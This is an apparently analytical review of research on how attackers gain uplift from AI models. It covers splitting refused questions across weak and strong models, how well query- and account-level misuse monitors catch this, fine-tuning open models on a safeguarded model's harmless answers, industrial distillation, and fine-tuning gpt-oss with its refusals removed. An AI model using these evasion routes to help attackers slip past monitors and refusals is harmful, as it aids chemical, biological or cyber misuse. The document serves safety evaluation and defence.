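As in 2024, some of the gain might come from the splitting itself. Brown and colleagues checked this with Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one. On the refused biology questions, accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions. On WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 will answer, splitting gave lower scores than asking GPT-4.1 directly. They conclude that splitting isn't a general way to get better answers and that the gain on refused questions comes from what the strong model contributes.

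The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second half needs more support. The WMDP test compares a strong model answering alone with a strong model whose answers pass through a weaker one, so some loss is to be expected. It doesn't show whether splitting tasks would help the weak model without a strong one.

An experiment in the appendix measures the effect of splitting alone. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions, answered them itself and then chose an option. It scored between 28% and 33%, depending on the number of sub-questions, and training it to write better ones made no clear difference. Splitting alone therefore added at most a few points over guessing. GPT-5's answers added 17 to 23 points over this control, which is slightly less than the uplift formula gives but still most of the gain.

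### The choice of baseline

The uplift also depends on *r*_weak, where the design has a serious weakness. Brown and colleagues treat an answer as correct if GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, agreed on it. Both open-weight models had therefore already given the accepted answer to every question in the benchmark, so an attacker who could run either one might not have needed GPT-5.

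The paper defends using strong models to build the test by pointing out that evaluators often have non-refusing versions of closed models that attackers can't get. That defence doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, which anyone can download. Relying on agreement also means that a mistake shared by all three models would count as the right answer, and a better model that avoided it would lose a point.

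The revised paper includes a test with stronger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often each model answered correctly alone and with a closed partner, using six sub-questions each time. The figures in brackets are the uplift in percentage points.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% (+37) | 81% (+47) |
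| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% (+26) | 83% (+33) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% (+10) | 88% (+20) |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% (0) | 85% (+12) |

On the same questions, GPT-5's uplift ranges from zero to 37 points depending on which open-weight model the attacker starts with, while the pair's score stays between 71% and 78%. The largest uplifts are partly artificial because Llama 3.1 and Kimi K2 refused some of the questions when working alone. An attacker would use an uncensored copy, which would raise the baseline and shrink the uplift.

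Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% on its own, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached only 50.6% with GPT-5's help. So an attacker with enough hardware for the larger model would have done better using it alone than using the smaller model with GPT-5.

Qwen3-235B reached only 73%, though one might expect 100% because its model family helped to set the answers. This could be because models often give different answers to the same question from one run to the next, or because the filtering used a different size of Qwen3 or different instructions. Brown and colleagues say that they spent less time tuning the splitting for these four models and that the pairs could probably do better. The estimate of zero uplift has a standard error of 6 points, so a modest uplift is possible there too.

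Gemini 2.5 added 12 points even to Qwen3-235B, and it added more than GPT-5 did to every open-weight model it was paired with. Closed models can therefore still help an attacker who has a strong open-weight model, but much less than the main experiment suggests.

Qwen2.5-7B is a reasonable baseline for an attacker with a laptop, but a poor one for the professional teams in Tse and colleagues' framework, who can rent or buy the hardware for a much larger model. Brown and colleagues give several reasons why the benchmark would still be useful if open-weight models caught up with closed ones.

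A weak model can stand in for a person with little expertise, so the uplift to the model gives a rough idea of the uplift to the person. This costs less than a human trial, though a real novice could also download a strong open-weight model. Speed matters too, since someone who can produce only one token a second at home gains a great deal from a hosted copy of the same model that produces a hundred. A closed service may also come with tools or private data that the attacker lacks. The 50 questions don't measure these advantages.

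Splitting also loses its purpose when the strong model is open-weight. In a test with 126 easier questions, Brown and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model and a much smaller Qwen model as the weak one. They scored 84% by splitting the questions, but a copy of Llama that they had fine-tuned to remove its refusals scored higher.

### Multiple-choice answers and real harm

Someone who gets 50.6% on a four-option test may know far fewer than half the answers. If they know a third of them and guess the rest, they will score about 50%. The options also gave the weak model information that a real attacker wouldn't have. It could see them when it wrote its sub-questions, so it could ask about each one.

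As with the 2024 leakage experiment, choosing the right option is far from carrying out a harmful project. A high score shows that the pair can find a piece of specialist knowledge, but the lack of that knowledge may not be what was holding an attacker back.

An advantage of this format over the 2024 pairs experiment is that a program can score the answer without judgement, as long as the accepted answer is right. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 read computer programs and judged whether they would work. Brown and colleagues share the questions only with researchers who apply for them.

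### Detection by query and by account

The benchmark also tests whether the closed model's provider could notice what the attacker is doing. Brown and colleagues measure this mainly with AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

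For this test, Brown and colleagues counted a sub-question as harmful if it came from one of the refused questions and as harmless if it came from an ordinary WMDP question. Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's model for filtering harmful text, had an AUC of 0.60 on these sub-questions, little better than chance, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After they trained it on a fifth of both kinds of sub-question, its AUC rose to 0.76 on sub-questions and 0.89 on jailbreak prompts. These are favourable conditions for the defender, because a provider would rarely have examples from the attack it wanted to catch.

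A sub-question that looks harmless alone may look suspicious alongside others from the same person. Brown and colleagues therefore built a detector that classifies whole accounts. It scores each query as it arrives and keeps a list of up to 30 of the user's most suspicious queries, from as many as 400. A language model then uses the list to decide whether the user is trying to cause harm. With Llama 3 70B in this role, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for accounts. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Much of the benefit therefore depends on using a model that can recognize what the queries have in common.

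The harmless users in this test asked about biology close to the dangerous kind. Most chatbot users ask about unrelated topics, so a provider might find it easier to tell attackers from ordinary users than the test's AUC indicates.

However, AUC does not account for how rare attackers are. A detector can put 86 pairs out of 100 in the right order and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because harmless users far outnumber attackers. When Brown and colleagues set their account-level detector to catch 90% of harmful cases, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct. The paper calls the remaining 81% to 87% a "false-positive rate", but that term normally means the share of harmless users whom a detector flags. Here it means the share of flags that are wrong, since it always adds up to 100% with the share that are correct.

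Judging single queries worked far worse than judging whole accounts when harmful queries were rare. Once they made up one in 400 or fewer, under 1% of the single-query detector's flags were correct, compared with 13% to 19% of the account-level detector's. The account-level flags would hardly justify closing accounts, but a provider could use them to decide which accounts a person or a more expensive model should review.

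Determined users can still weaken account-level detection by changing how they use the service. The method also works only if the provider knows which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could ask for stronger proof of identity or payment, much as banks do.

### What one provider can see

As in the 2024 experiments, the provider sees only what reaches the strong model. Brown and colleagues can label a sub-question as harmful because they know which question it came from, but a provider would have to infer this from the sub-questions.

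OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Russian-speaking users who split up harmful tasks while developing malicious software. According to the company's investigators, the model refused direct requests, and the users then asked for pieces of code that weren't harmful in themselves and probably put them together elsewhere.

More than one AI company may hold part of the record. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding malicious users who appeared to work with several AI models. It added in the February 2026 edition that such people may use different models at different stages of the same operation. Each provider's account-level detector would then have only that provider's share of the queries, which may be too small or too ordinary to stand out. Brown and colleagues' experiments do not cover this situation.

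### Monitoring since the benchmark

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, extended monitoring from one account to many. Their simulated attacker used gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, to direct several agents running on the closed model GPT-5.2, each of which saw only a narrow piece of the work. On a set of difficult security exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone in a standard scaffold and 36.7% to 40.0% when directing GPT-5.2. The scaffold also differed between the two set-ups, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5.2 itself. Still, gpt-oss-120b is a more demanding baseline than Qwen2.5-7B.

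An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all of the attacks contained in a single conversation but only about a fifth of those spread over many. The new monitor gives each request the same kind of score, then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This happens rarely, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

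With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% while refusing 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, with both refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in one test stream.

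The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a commercial service probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each attack. The monitor also doesn't have access to the instructions that give gpt-oss-120b the full task.

Split-up harmful tasks can be much easier to detect inside a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, and the monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split-up tasks. This is compatible with the 0.60 for sub-questions because in these transcripts one user gives every sub-request to one agent, which carries out the whole task, including the harmful step. An attacker who combines models can carry out that step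 on their own computer.

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the monitors flagged attacks in time. They counted a flag as correct only if it came after the agent had first committed to something harmful and no later than the moment it carried out the attacker's goal. A flag raised after an agent has sent out stolen data can help an investigation, but it is too late to stop the data getting out. All the monitors did poorly on split-up tasks by this measure, despite the high AUC.

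OpenAI works at both levels, the conversation and the actor. In its October 2025 report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the company said it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The April 2026 system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists a conversation monitor and "actor level enforcement" as separate safeguards against cyber misuse.

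Account-level measures also affect people doing legitimate work. When OpenAI introduced cyber safeguards for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it restricted some accounts and let their owners regain access through a vetting programme. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI acknowledged that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. That would affect fewer legitimate users, but it could lose some of the advantage that both Brown papers found in judging requests together, unless the new checks also take earlier requests into account.

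OpenAI still restricts access to its most capable cyber models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, when activity looks suspicious. According to its developer guide *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit a user's access while it reviews activity that passes certain thresholds.

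## Training an open model on a closed model's harmless answers

The detectors that Brown and colleagues built look for pieces of a harmful task among a user's queries, so they would find nothing if the user asked the closed model only about harmless subjects and then trained an open-weight model on the answers. In January 2026, Jackson Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much an open-weight model gains from such training in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. Several of them work at Anthropic, and most of their experiments used one of its Claude models as the closed model.

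### How the attack works

The attacker first writes questions about a harmless subject close to the harmful one, then collects a strong closed model's answers, and finally fine-tunes an uncensored open-weight model on the questions and answers. The attacker never asks the closed model for anything dangerous, so it has no reason to refuse.

In the school example, the pupil would stop asking the tutor about the French Revolution. They would collect its explanations of several thousand other historical events, train the small model on them, and then have the small model write the essay alone. The pupil hopes this will make the small model better at history in general, including the Revolution.

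Because the two models meet only during training, the provider's only chance to intervene comes while the attacker is still asking ordinary questions.

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested the attack on eight requests for help with chemical weapons, which earlier researchers had used to test a closed model's filters. They chose the subject partly because one small mistake can ruin a procedure, so only accurate answers are useful. They had a model screen the training material and drop whatever it rated as useful for weapons, so that any gain would come from harmless answers. A real attacker would have no reason to do this screening. They also started from uncensored copies of the open-weight models, so the training didn't have to remove any refusals.

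### Performance gap recovered

They report the gain as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*m*(F) − *m*(W)) / (*m*(S) − *m*(W))

Here *m* is the score on the harmful tasks, W is the weak open-weight model before training, F is the same model after fine-tuning, and S is the strong model without active safeguards. Suppose W scores 0.8, S scores 2.6 and F scores 1.5. Fine-tuning raised the weak model's score by 0.7 of the 1.8 points separating it from the strong model, so the PGR is 0.7 / 1.8, or about 39%. The PGR is 0% if fine-tuning doesn't change the score and 100% if the fine-tuned model matches the strong one. It is negative if fine-tuning lowers the score and above 100% if the fine-tuned model outscores the strong one.

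The ratio doesn't measure how good the strong model is. If the strong model's instructions would fail in a laboratory, an attacker who has closed 39% of the gap to them has gained very little.

### The main result and its controls

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, closed an average of 38.8% of the gap between it and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet across the eight tasks. The smallest of the four open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, closed 24.7%, and the other two fell in between.

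Some of the improvement could come from the fine-tuning itself or from public information, so Kaunismaa and colleagues ran a control for each possibility. In one, they repeated the procedure but had the open-weight model write both the questions and the answers. In the other, they trained the open-weight model on about 14 million tokens of free online textbooks, from school to undergraduate level, compared with 9.7 million tokens from Claude. Both controls produced small gains or made the model worse, so most of the improvement must have come from the quality of Claude's answers.

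They conclude that closed frontier models might "uniquely enable" this kind of gain, but the controls don't establish this, because neither covers an attacker who uses a strong open-weight model as the teacher. In the same paper, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.3 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale of 0 to 8, on a set of harmless research-level chemistry questions. Someone with access to R1 could probably have trained Llama on its answers, or skipped the training and used R1. Brown and colleagues' benchmark had much the same problem. The controls do establish that Claude's answers taught Llama more than Llama's own answers or introductory textbooks could.

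### Stronger teachers, more data and closer subjects

Answers from more capable closed models improved the open model more. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same Llama model on answers from several Anthropic and OpenAI models, and each newer release in a family produced a larger improvement. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, Llama recovered 71.1% of the gap, and about 180% on one of the eight tasks.

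These percentages use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model S even when a newer model was the teacher. In the invented example, a PGR of 71% means that the trained model scores about 2.1. If the newer teacher scored 4.0 on the same tasks, the trained model would have covered only 40% of the distance to it. So the 71.1% means that Llama came fairly close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model less than a year older than its teacher, but not necessarily to the teacher itself, Claude 4 Opus.

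More training data also helped. On some tasks the gain levelled off after 500 examples, but on others it was still growing at 10,000, the most the researchers tried.

The results depended heavily on the subject of the harmless questions. Training on the subject closest to the harmful tasks recovered 33.7% of the gap, and training on a neighbouring topic in the same branch of chemistry recovered 28.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Training on biology recovered 16.9%, and training on two sets of questions from a different branch of chemistry recovered 11.2% and 7.4%.

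This pattern helps to rule out the possibility that Llama only learned to write like Claude. Claude's answers in the distant subjects were similar in length and formatting to those in the close one, but training on them helped much less. Style may still account for a few points, since even the least useful subject produced some gain.

What Llama learned is less clear. For four of the tasks, Kaunismaa and colleagues checked how often its answers followed a correct overall approach. After training, the share rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. There were 40 answers per task, so the rise from 0% to 11% was about four answers. Training seems to have taught the model some facts and made it forget others. When the researchers gave both models the correct approach, the trained one generally used it as well as the original did, or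 better, which suggests that much of the gain was in general competence rather than particular facts.

### Grading answers that nobody will try out

All of these percentages depend on the score *m*, which is hard to assign because nobody should carry out the instructions being scored. Earlier researchers had used keyword rubrics, which list technical terms that often appear in good answers, and counted how many appeared in each new answer. This method can miss errors in the procedure. For example, if a rubric for a sponge cake gave points for flour, eggs and an oven at 180 degrees, a recipe that said to bake the flour at 180 degrees before adding the eggs would get full marks.

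Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced the rubric with an "anchored comparison". A strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the answer with a set of reference answers on three or four parts of the task and gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means as good as the references. The references can contain mistakes because they only have to be the same for every answer.

Another model planted realistic mistakes in good answers to test the two grading methods. The rubrics lowered the score for 10.5% of the mistakes, and the comparison method did so for 50.9%. The comparison method caught 72.6% of the most obvious mistakes, but it still missed about half overall, which is a high miss rate in a field where one wrong detail can spoil the whole result.

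They also scored about 2,000 expert-checked, published procedures for harmless chemistry. On the rubrics, these scored about level with Llama's answers and far below Claude's, because the researchers had drawn the keywords from answers written by models. The published procedures ranked highest under the comparison method. The researchers add that the questions were unusually difficult, so this check probably makes rubrics look worse than they are on the weapons tasks.

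The measured strength of the attack depends on the grading method. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap when graded with rubrics, the older method, but 38.8% with the newer one. Both methods favour longer answers, so the researchers controlled for length to make sure that training hadn't simply made Llama's answers longer.

### What the experts' ratings show

Chemistry experts then read 120 pairs of answers on four of the eight tasks and judged which answer in each pair would be more useful to a novice. The comparison method agreed with them 88% of the time, the rubrics 75%, and a rule that always picked the longer answer 72%. The rubrics were worse than answer length at predicting how strongly the experts preferred an answer, with a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.43 for length and 0.54 for the comparison method.

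The 88% is good evidence that the comparison method ranks answers roughly as an expert would. It is weaker evidence for the main result, because only 18 of the 120 pairs compared the trained Llama with the original. Many of the others compared Claude with one of the two Llamas, and answers that differ widely in quality are easier to rank. The grader's verdicts were also less consistent when the answers were close in quality.

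An expert who prefers one set of instructions to another has judged that it contains fewer or less serious errors, but hasn't tried to follow it. The ratings don't measure whether a novice could get the materials and equipment, has the practical skill, could tell when a step had gone wrong, and could avoid attracting attention. A preference is also relative, so an expert can prefer one of two procedures even if both would fail.

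The chance of success doesn't have to rise in proportion to the score. If a procedure has ten steps and any error makes it fail, an answer that gets eight steps right is much better than one that gets four right, but both fail. A model could therefore recover 39% of the gap and give a novice almost no extra chance of succeeding. The last few points could also matter far more than the first ones, which is a reason to take seriously the larger gains from stronger teachers.

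Kaunismaa and colleagues say that the trained models don't match the closed ones, so their claim about present danger is fairly modest. They worry that if a future closed model goes far past some threshold of dangerous ability, an open-weight model trained on its harmless answers might cross the same threshold.

### How much the safeguards still help

To test whether safeguards on the closed model make a difference, the researchers trained one copy of Llama on answers about chemical weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards, and another on harmless chemistry answers from the same model. They kept the chemicals in the eight test tasks out of the harmful set. The harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap and the harmless ones 33.7%. By this measure, an attacker limited to harmless answers loses about a third of the benefit.

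That understates what refusals achieve, because an attacker who could get Claude to answer the harmful requests directly would not need to train anything and would, by definition, recover 100% of the gap. But harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus taught Llama more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (71.1% against 50.9%), so the protection from withholding harmful answers can disappear within about one generation of closed models.

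Stricter filters gave almost no protection against this attack, even when they were too strict to be useful to a chemistry student. The researchers tried the attack on a version of Claude that Anthropic had surrounded with classifiers, programs that block text about chemical weapons. This version had held up well against thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions in the original set and wouldn't name the easiest and safest chemical to make. The researchers then wrote a different set of harmless questions that it would answer. Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap from those answers, compared with 47.2% from an unguarded Claude model.

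### Companies that copy closed models

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 American developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission on an enormous scale.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers as training data. OpenAI told a US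 congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

In September, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the same accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of how they develop AI. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025.

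China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article adds that American companies have a commercial reason to object, since they sell access to models whose abilities a rival could copy and give away. Computer Weekly and Tom's Hardware point out that the American developers face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

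Most of this is commercial imitation, not misuse in the sense of the Kaunismaa study, and breaking a company's terms of service on a vast scale doesn't show that anyone wanted a weapon. The companies wanted better general products, and in February Anthropic listed the abilities they were after as reasoning, coding and tool use. An attacker of the kind Kaunismaa and colleagues describe wants one harmful ability, starts with a model that doesn't refuse, and hides the purpose of the questions.

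Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Answers to harmless questions indeed don't teach a model when to refuse, but a company can add its own refusal training, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model whether or not its developer copied anything. The ability that copying adds seems a more serious concern, because anyone who downloads the model gets some of the closed model's competence without having to collect its answers.

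The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* cites an October post in which Anthropic says that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, drew hacking abilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3. Z.ai, which helped to write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. A US centre that assesses AI models rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far, but the rating does not measure how much of that ability came from copied answers.

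Anthropic also reports from its own research that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Kaunismaa and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on distant subjects helps much less. Both could be right, because the companies allegedly collected millions of exchanges, often including Claude's written-out reasoning, and general reasoning ability may transfer more widely than what a model learns from a few thousand chemistry answers. But the September report gives no scores or method for its claim, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, so the published experiment deserves more weight for now.

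### Defences against copying

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and claims a false positive rate below 0.1%. All of these figures come from the company itself.

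The new measures mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which is the most valuable material for a competitor. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on ordinary answers, which any paying customer receives. The measures would probably do little to stop that unless they led Anthropic to close the account.

In February Anthropic described the signs of a copying campaign as huge volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow range of subjects. The main chemistry experiment used only about 5,000 answers, roughly 1/3,000 of the number of exchanges in the campaigns that the company disclosed that month. A detector that looks for huge volume could easily miss it, and a misuse classifier would be given only harmless chemistry.

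Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers check who their customers are, or limit advanced scientific help to people they have vetted. This would be somewhat less convenient for legitimate chemists, and it would not stop attackers from using answers they have already collected. They also suggest that developers of open-weight models test before release how much their models gain from this kind of training, and allow for the stronger closed models that will come later.

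## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss with web search and agent tools

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how much an attacker could gain by fine-tuning it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe removing the model's refusals, training it further in biology and hacking, and giving it a web browser and a computer terminal.

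Before this test, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates measure the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The simulated attacker knows machine learning well, has good software for training models, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker roughly fits the professional team in Tse and colleagues' framework, though OpenAI's researchers used the company's own best training methods, which few such teams could match. They worked with a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

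The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it did about as well as before on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Wallace and colleagues also trained a biology version and a cyber version. The biology version's training used specialist questions and the web-research tasks OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product, and it could search the web while it reasoned. The cyber version's training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break a deliberately vulnerable program or code to find hidden text. This version worked in a terminal with standard security-testing software and could also browse the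 web.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, which sets a "High" level for each field. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both fields, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 would probably be below High too.

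### Why the biology scores rose

The four main biology tests cover different things, and the fine-tuned model did much better on some than on others. The table draws on the paper and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts |
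| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about things people learn from practical work | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for procedures that aren't online | 36.4% | Below the experts |

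Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. The effect of refusals is clearest on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. Much of that rise reflects knowledge the model already had. The other three tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, which the released model rarely refused, so removing refusals could add little.

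The effect of search is harder to isolate. The researchers concentrated on browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had found that it substantially raises scores on its biology tests. But gpt-oss could already use a browser on release, and the biology version was also trained on specialist data. Its lead over a copy that had only had its refusals removed therefore combines the effects of search and specialist data.

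Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, both from memory and with a tool for searching a library of papers. Each question required a fact from a particular scientific paper. Search raised the models' scores greatly, and this was the only test in its group on which they didn't score below human experts. The library held every paper the questions came from, so searching it was easier than searching the open web.

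Meta also notes that good tools can hide differences between models. If every model does well once it can search, a new release will look no more dangerous than the models already available. That would fairly describe the risk the release adds, but scores from tests without search would understate what an attacker could do with any of these models.

gpt-oss remained worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after Wallace and colleagues gave it web search and trained it specifically to spot errors that o3 had planted in procedures from the internet. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems and reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that ProtocolQA, which tests this skill, was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts. Much of the case for rating gpt-oss and o3 below High therefore depended on this skill.

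The browser was also more limited than an attacker's would be. To test the model's own troubleshooting skill on ProtocolQA, the researchers had to block sites that hold published procedures, because a model that found the original could compare it with the version in the question. But someone with a real published procedure could look up the original, so the score is a weaker measure of how much search would help that person.

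The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on every biology test except Tacit Knowledge, where it led by one point. In OpenAI's model card, which gives results for the released version, o3 also leads on that test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests and found the fine-tuned model about level with o3 on average.

OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the model's original training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To see whether the reduction mattered, the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount. The two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an attacker might not gain much quickly by restoring the missing data. They also say that putting back the filtered documents could help,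 but they didn't try it. Halving the data is a mild form of filtering, so the comparison is weak evidence about stricter filters or whether search could make up for them.

### Why the hacking scores barely moved

The researchers kept a set of professional-level challenges out of training for the final test. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Fine-tuning raised the score slightly, by less than the margin of error. In OpenAI's model card, the cyber version scores three percentage points below o3.

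Removing refusals did not improve the model's results, because the released model never refused these challenges. But Meta saw several possible "soft refusals" on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges, where gpt-oss-120b gave general advice instead of attempting a solution. The two teams may have counted refusals differently, or the challenges may have prompted different behaviour. Soft refusals may explain a small part of the model's weakness in hacking.

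The browser hardly helped either. Wallace and colleagues used a language model to classify the attempts. In 74% of them, the cyber version didn't try to browse, and browsing found something that helped it make progress 4% of the time. If the 4% is a share of all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of the attempts that used it. If it is a share of only the attempts that used the browser, browsing helped in about 1% of all attempts.

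Training rewarded the model for solving challenges with a browser available, so it would probably have learned to search more if searching had often helped. But the researchers had blocked every site they could find that held a solution or the source code for any of the challenges. This was necessary to stop the model from copying answers, but it may have removed useful reference pages too. Capture-the-flag challenges are also puzzles written for competitions, whereas an attacker trying to exploit a known flaw in widely used software may find detailed descriptions of it online. The 4% is therefore weak evidence about such attacks.

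Most of the failures came from weaknesses in carrying out long tasks and had little to do with missing information. The model misjudged how long its tools would run, wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes in calling tools, and dropped promising approaches too early. Sometimes it gave up and guessed the answer. gpt-oss had already had extensive training in long tasks before its release, and training on a few hundred more challenges made little difference.

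The harder tests were five cyber ranges, small simulated networks in which the model must chain several steps together to reach a goal. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty, and Wallace and colleagues expect a security professional could solve them all. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, but OpenAI's model card reports that none did.

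Every model scored zero, which shows that they were far from able to attack a network alone. The scores don't show whether the browser or the training helped, because a model that completed four steps out of five would score the same as one that failed at the first. Meta found such partial progress on ten practice machines from the site Hack The Box. It gave its models a description of the weaknesses and, after each failure, the correct result of that step. They completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average, but none broke into any machine.

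These scores describe the models of mid-2025. A 2026 report by TechInformed describes an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, completing a simulated network attack.

### A stronger teacher and more attempts

Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways of raising the cyber scores. None added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on records of successful attempts by an internal model, a precursor to o3. Kaunismaa and colleagues used a similar method for chemistry, but here it brought no improvement. One difference is that the chemistry answers taught facts and general competence in a subject, whereas these records showed how another model had worked through a series of commands. A model that copies them may not have learned how to proceed when its own attempt goes differently. The researchers suspected a mismatch of this kind and had gpt-oss reword the records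 in its own style before training, but that didn't help either.

In one scaffold-level method, the researchers had the model suggest several possible next steps and choose the best one, which raised its scores only slightly. In biology, they had several copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, which did not improve scores.

The simplest approach is to let the model keep trying until it succeeds. To estimate how many attempts this would take, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

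pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in *k* attempts, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* reflects how similar the attempts are. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent, so when *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99%. If *α* is 0.5, the model repeats the same mistakes, so 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones and the chance falls to 40%.

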